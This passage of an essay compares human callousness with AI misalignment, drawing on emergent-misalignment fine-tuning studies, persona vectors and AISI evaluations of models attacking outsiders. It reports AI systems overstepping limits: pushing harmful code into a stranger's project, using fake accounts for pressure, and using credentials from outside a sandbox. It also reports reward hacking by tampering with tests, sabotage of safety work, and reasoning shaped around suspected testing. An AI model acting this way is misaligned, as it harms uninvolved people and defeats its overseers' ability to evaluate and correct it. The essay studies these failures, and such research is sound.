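One model also differs somewhat from one person. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes a theory in which a model trained only to predict text can simulate many characters, and later training makes it favor one of them. If so, a model that is usually kind might still be able to play a callous character. A million copies would be a little more like a million people, but whatever brought out the callous character in one copy could bring it out in all the others.

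Developers can test a model and start again if it fails. Suppose a test catches 90% of callous models and never rejects a kind one. If 1% of runs produce a callous model, only about 0.1% of the models that pass will be callous. The chance that at least one of 20 passing models is callous is then about 2%, compared with 18% without the test.

The same test is nearly useless if callousness is the normal result of training. If 99% of runs produced a callous model, about 11% of all models would pass, and 91% of those would be callous. Byrnes makes a similar point about looking inside an AI for signs of scheming. If scheming is the natural result of the training, rerunning it will produce another schemer. If developers instead train the AI until the signs disappear, they may only teach it to hide them.

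### How the lesson depends on the cause

If callousness in people is mostly random variation around a reasonable amount of concern, developers should train for that amount of concern and test each model for callousness. A good training method would still occasionally produce a callous model, but testing would catch most of these.

If callousness spreads where exploiting others brings an advantage, the lesson for training an AI concerns what the training rewards. Suppose an AI is learning to write computer programs and earns one point for each program that passes a set of tests. Its honest attempts pass 60% of the time. It can also cheat by tampering with the tests, which earns the point unless someone catches it, in which case it gets nothing. Cheating earns more on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 40%. If getting caught loses it a point, cheating earns more only when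 that chance is below 20%. Running the same training again wouldn't help, because every run would have the same incentive.

Ordinary variation is the better-supported explanation of human callousness, but callousness in an AI may have a different cause. Developers could choose a sensible goal and still accidentally reward cheating. Byrnes notes that this kind of fault occurred in some early training on tasks with checkable answers, where models succeeded by lying and cheating.

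On Mealey's account of sociopathy, cheats stay rare because everyone else becomes more careful as cheating spreads. AI training may lack this check. If the tests are fixed, a trick that works once can work a million times, so nothing holds cheating at 2% of the AI's behavior. Developers can fix the tricks they discover, but the AI will go on earning rewards for the ones they miss.

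## Do AI models show capability and kindness coming apart?

AI models can be capable without behaving well. A little extra training can turn a capable model malevolent, and successive models from one company can treat the same stranger very differently. But nobody has shown that a model's good conduct comes from concern for others, so these results cover only the behavior we would expect from a kind person.

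Models are in some ways easier to study than people. Researchers can train copies of one model in different ways, rerun a situation hundreds of times and record the model's internal activity. They can also give a model a psychopathy questionnaire, but the answers prove little, and the model's behavior is better evidence. A model has been trained on a lot of text about such questionnaires, and if you tell it to play a ruthless banker, it will answer like one. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models gave more flattering answers to a personality test when they were given enough questions to recognize it, with GPT-4's scores shifting by 1.2 human standard deviations.

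### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw.

The fine-tuned model then gave malevolent answers to questions unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

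They also fine-tuned a copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That copy did not become malevolent, so the code alone wasn't enough. The difference seems to be that the original examples showed someone quietly harming the person they were supposed to help.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, one of the larger effects.

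The evidence on general ability is less complete. When Betley's group trained a smaller open model on insecure code, about a third of its answers became incoherent, so the training had damaged more than its conduct. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice instead, and these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. This shows fairly clearly that conduct can worsen while fluency remains. It is weaker evidence that the models could still reason and plan as well as before, because an answer can be coherent without being intelligent.

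### Easily removed, or all one trait?

A pessimist can read these results as showing that kindness is a thin layer on top of a capable system, since a few thousand examples were enough to damage it and none of them taught the model to hate anyone.

An optimist can reply that the breadth of the damage is good news. In people, these bad habits are mostly separate, so a locksmith's apprentice who learned to fit weak locks wouldn't start praising dictators. If teaching a model one bad habit produces all the others, then good conduct in models may be a single trait, and training that strengthens one part of it could strengthen the rest. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found some support for this when a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to undo most of the misalignment.

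Both readings could be true, since a trait can be unified and also fragile. On either one, good conduct would be separable from fluency. The readings differ on whether good conduct itself has separable parts, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Several results favor a single trait. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar internal changes in models fine-tuned separately on different bad data, and used the change from one model to suppress misalignment in another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow bad habit equally well but behave better elsewhere. They found no strong example.

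But Zhang and colleagues also report that the misalignment affected some questions much more than others. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, so the damage seems to follow existing weaknesses. And similar internal changes don't prove that the same parts of the network are responsible. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) raises this question and points out that two tasks can use overlapping parts of a network for different purposes.

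The Llama experiment provides a more direct test. After the fine-tuning, the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two methods to adjust its internal activity toward honesty. Its honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, well above where it had started, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. If good conduct were a single trait, raising honesty past its original level should have removed nearly all the misalignment, but it removed only about half.

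### Directions for malice and warmth

To adjust a model toward honesty, researchers first have to find something inside it that corresponds to honesty. At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed an automated way to find the pattern of activations that goes with a character trait, and called these patterns persona vectors.

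The method starts from a description of a trait, such as "evil". One set of instructions tells the model to show the trait and another tells it not to. The researchers average the activations over each set of responses and subtract:

*v* = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Chen and colleagues change the model's behavior by replacing its activations *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* makes the model more evil and a negative one makes it less so. They can also measure how far the activations lie along *v*, without changing them, for warning that the trait is increasing. When they fine-tuned models on various kinds of bad data, how far a model moved along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly it then showed the trait (*r* = .76 to .97).

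*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes a later study that found ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of human personality. The researchers could combine traits by adding the corresponding vectors.

Finding a vector for malice doesn't in itself show that malice is separate from intelligence, because you can subtract one average from another for any two sets of responses, and the result may include differences you didn't intend. Moving the model along the vector and seeing what else changes is more informative. Chen and colleagues found that steering a finished model away from a bad trait could also lower its score on a broad test of knowledge, especially when they steered strongly. This resembles the brain injuries that removed both concern and good judgment, although the damage to the model's general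 ability was usually much smaller than the change in its character.

Another of their results links capability and kindness more closely. Fine-tuning on mathematics with mistakes in the working made some models more evil, although the mistakes harmed no one. Callousness and lower intelligence may share some causes in people, but a more likely explanation in the models is that confident errors suggest an unreliable author, and the model takes on more of that author's character than the researchers intended.

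*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced this character to internal features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to stand for one thing. It compared four open models before and after bad fine-tuning. Features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm had become stronger, and those related to safety and to being an assistant had become weaker. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features in misaligned models returned their behavior almost to normal.

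Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents of the kind used to train such models for text that activated these features. They found stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned from ordinary human writing how villains talk, and the fine-tuning made them more likely to talk that way.

Emergent misalignment looks more like a character the model could already play than like human callousness, in which, on the best account, other people's distress counts for too little. A model that generates text about wanting to enslave humanity also isn't showing a callous person's indifference. So these experiments are good evidence that character and fluency can separate in a language model, but weak evidence about whether a capable system would lack concern by default.

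These results also provide little evidence about whether capability and kindness have separate origins. The model learned grammar, facts and how villains behave from the same text by the same method. As in Plaut's reading network, parts that researchers can now adjust separately developed together.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to be warmer and checked whether this changed their accuracy.

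The training data consisted of existing replies rewritten to sound more caring. The instructions were to empathize with the user's situation, reassure them, validate their feelings and write like a trusted friend, while keeping every fact and all the technical content the same. There was therefore no obvious reason for the models to learn anything false.

The warm models still made more errors than the originals, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly if the user sounded sad. Training models to be cold did not have the same effect, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the errors.

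The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so kindness doesn't seem to have reduced their intelligence. They apparently still had the knowledge but more often failed to use it when the truth was unwelcome. Perhaps training that rewarded them for validating people's feelings also taught them to validate people's beliefs.

Warmth of this sort isn't the same as kindness. Suppose a man tells a model that his wife has left him, he has stopped sleeping, and he plans to stop taking his heart medication because he read that it causes insomnia. A warm model might tell him that his decision makes sense and that he knows his own body. A model that cared what happened to him would tell him to call his doctor before stopping. Ibrahim and colleagues separated a caring manner from care for the truth, and a person in trouble often needs the truth.

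### Do more capable models behave better?

More intelligent people tend to show slightly more concern for others. There is no comparable figure for AI models, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) compares eight recent models on the same set of tests. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

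They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had to break into a practice computer system after earlier attempts had failed. The model could keep trying or attack outsiders uninvolved in the exercise, such as the author of publicly available software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it stopped short.

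| Model | Maker | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
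| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Anthropic's rate rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models. A correlation between capability and attack rate across eight models from two companies would mean very little, and it would mostly reflect how the companies trained each model, which they can change in a few months.

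The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into practical obstacles, so its clean record is poor evidence of good character. If weak models are harmless partly because they are weak, some of the rise in attacks from one model to the next will come from greater ability rather than from a change in how much weight the model gives to anyone's interests. Opus 4.8 also ran into a practical obstacle. It reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit a limit on the amount of text it could process, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate could otherwise have been higher.

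The models rank differently on other tests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it used an automated assessment to rate the model's level of misaligned behavior, which it found to be low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, which almost never attacked outsiders in the AISI scenarios, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. So a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another, which is further evidence that good conduct is not a single trait. In separate research on whether models would undermine safety work, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to continue it.

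The newest models are the best evidence that capability can rise while conduct improves. Anthropic tested several models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with deliberate gaps that a model could exploit. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 is also the more capable model. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

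But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Suppose it never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and was otherwise as willing to leave as Mythos 5. It would then have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. It seems likelier that some of the improvement is real, but we can't assume that all of it is. In the AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models that attacked less raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether those models are better behaved or better at recognizing a test.

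### The AISI incident

The simulated scenarios followed a real incident. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

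During the attack, the model described the software's author as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it would have stopped if it had known the author was real. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the author was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

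After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and was outside the scope of its task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. That is alarming, but the prohibition greatly reduced the attacks, while facts about the victim had no effect that the experiment could detect. Someone who cared about the victim would have stopped on learning that he or she was real.

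This looks a lot like the psychopathic pattern of knowing without caring. It may be even closer to Newman's account of psychopathy as a narrow focus on the current goal. The models mentioned harm to real people in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When a researcher asked about the same information, they answered correctly.

Other models showed the gap too. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the author was real.

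### Where the comparison with callous people fails

Unlike a blackmailer, who knows that his victim is real, Mythos 5 often wrote that its target wasn't, so it may have had a false belief about the situation instead of a lack of concern. But it reached that belief through bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 that models gave when asked whether the author was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the author was artificial because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real outsider, so this outsider couldn't be real. Every bad argument they found favored the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic describes similar "biased reasoning" in its own incidents, along with recklessness.

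Mythos 5 made these errors of judgment more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so they don't come from a general lack of ability. If they did, that might suggest that kindness and intelligence share a source. Its reasoning seems to have gone wrong mainly where a correct answer would have meant giving up on the task.

It is also unclear whether the model "knew" in the sense that a person does. One copy of the model answered the question, and a separate copy carried out the attack without ever having to answer it. By contrast, a man who admits that blackmail is cruel and later commits it is one person with one memory. In one follow-up, the researchers asked the model about the author after every turn of the attack. As the work went on, the model more often answered that the author was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. So working on the task may have weakened the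 model's correct judgment, rather than leaving it intact but unused.

The motives differ as well. A callous person usually hurts others to get something for himself. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was most likely biased toward completing its assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish. The harm to others is no less, but an overzealous employee who mistreats outsiders for his employer's sake may be a better comparison than a psychopath.

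The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favored models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them continue. Their evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the details of the training. If they are right, this is a milder version of what Byrnes expects from training by results. The same training that taught the models to persist through long, difficult work would also have taught them to overlook people who got in the way.
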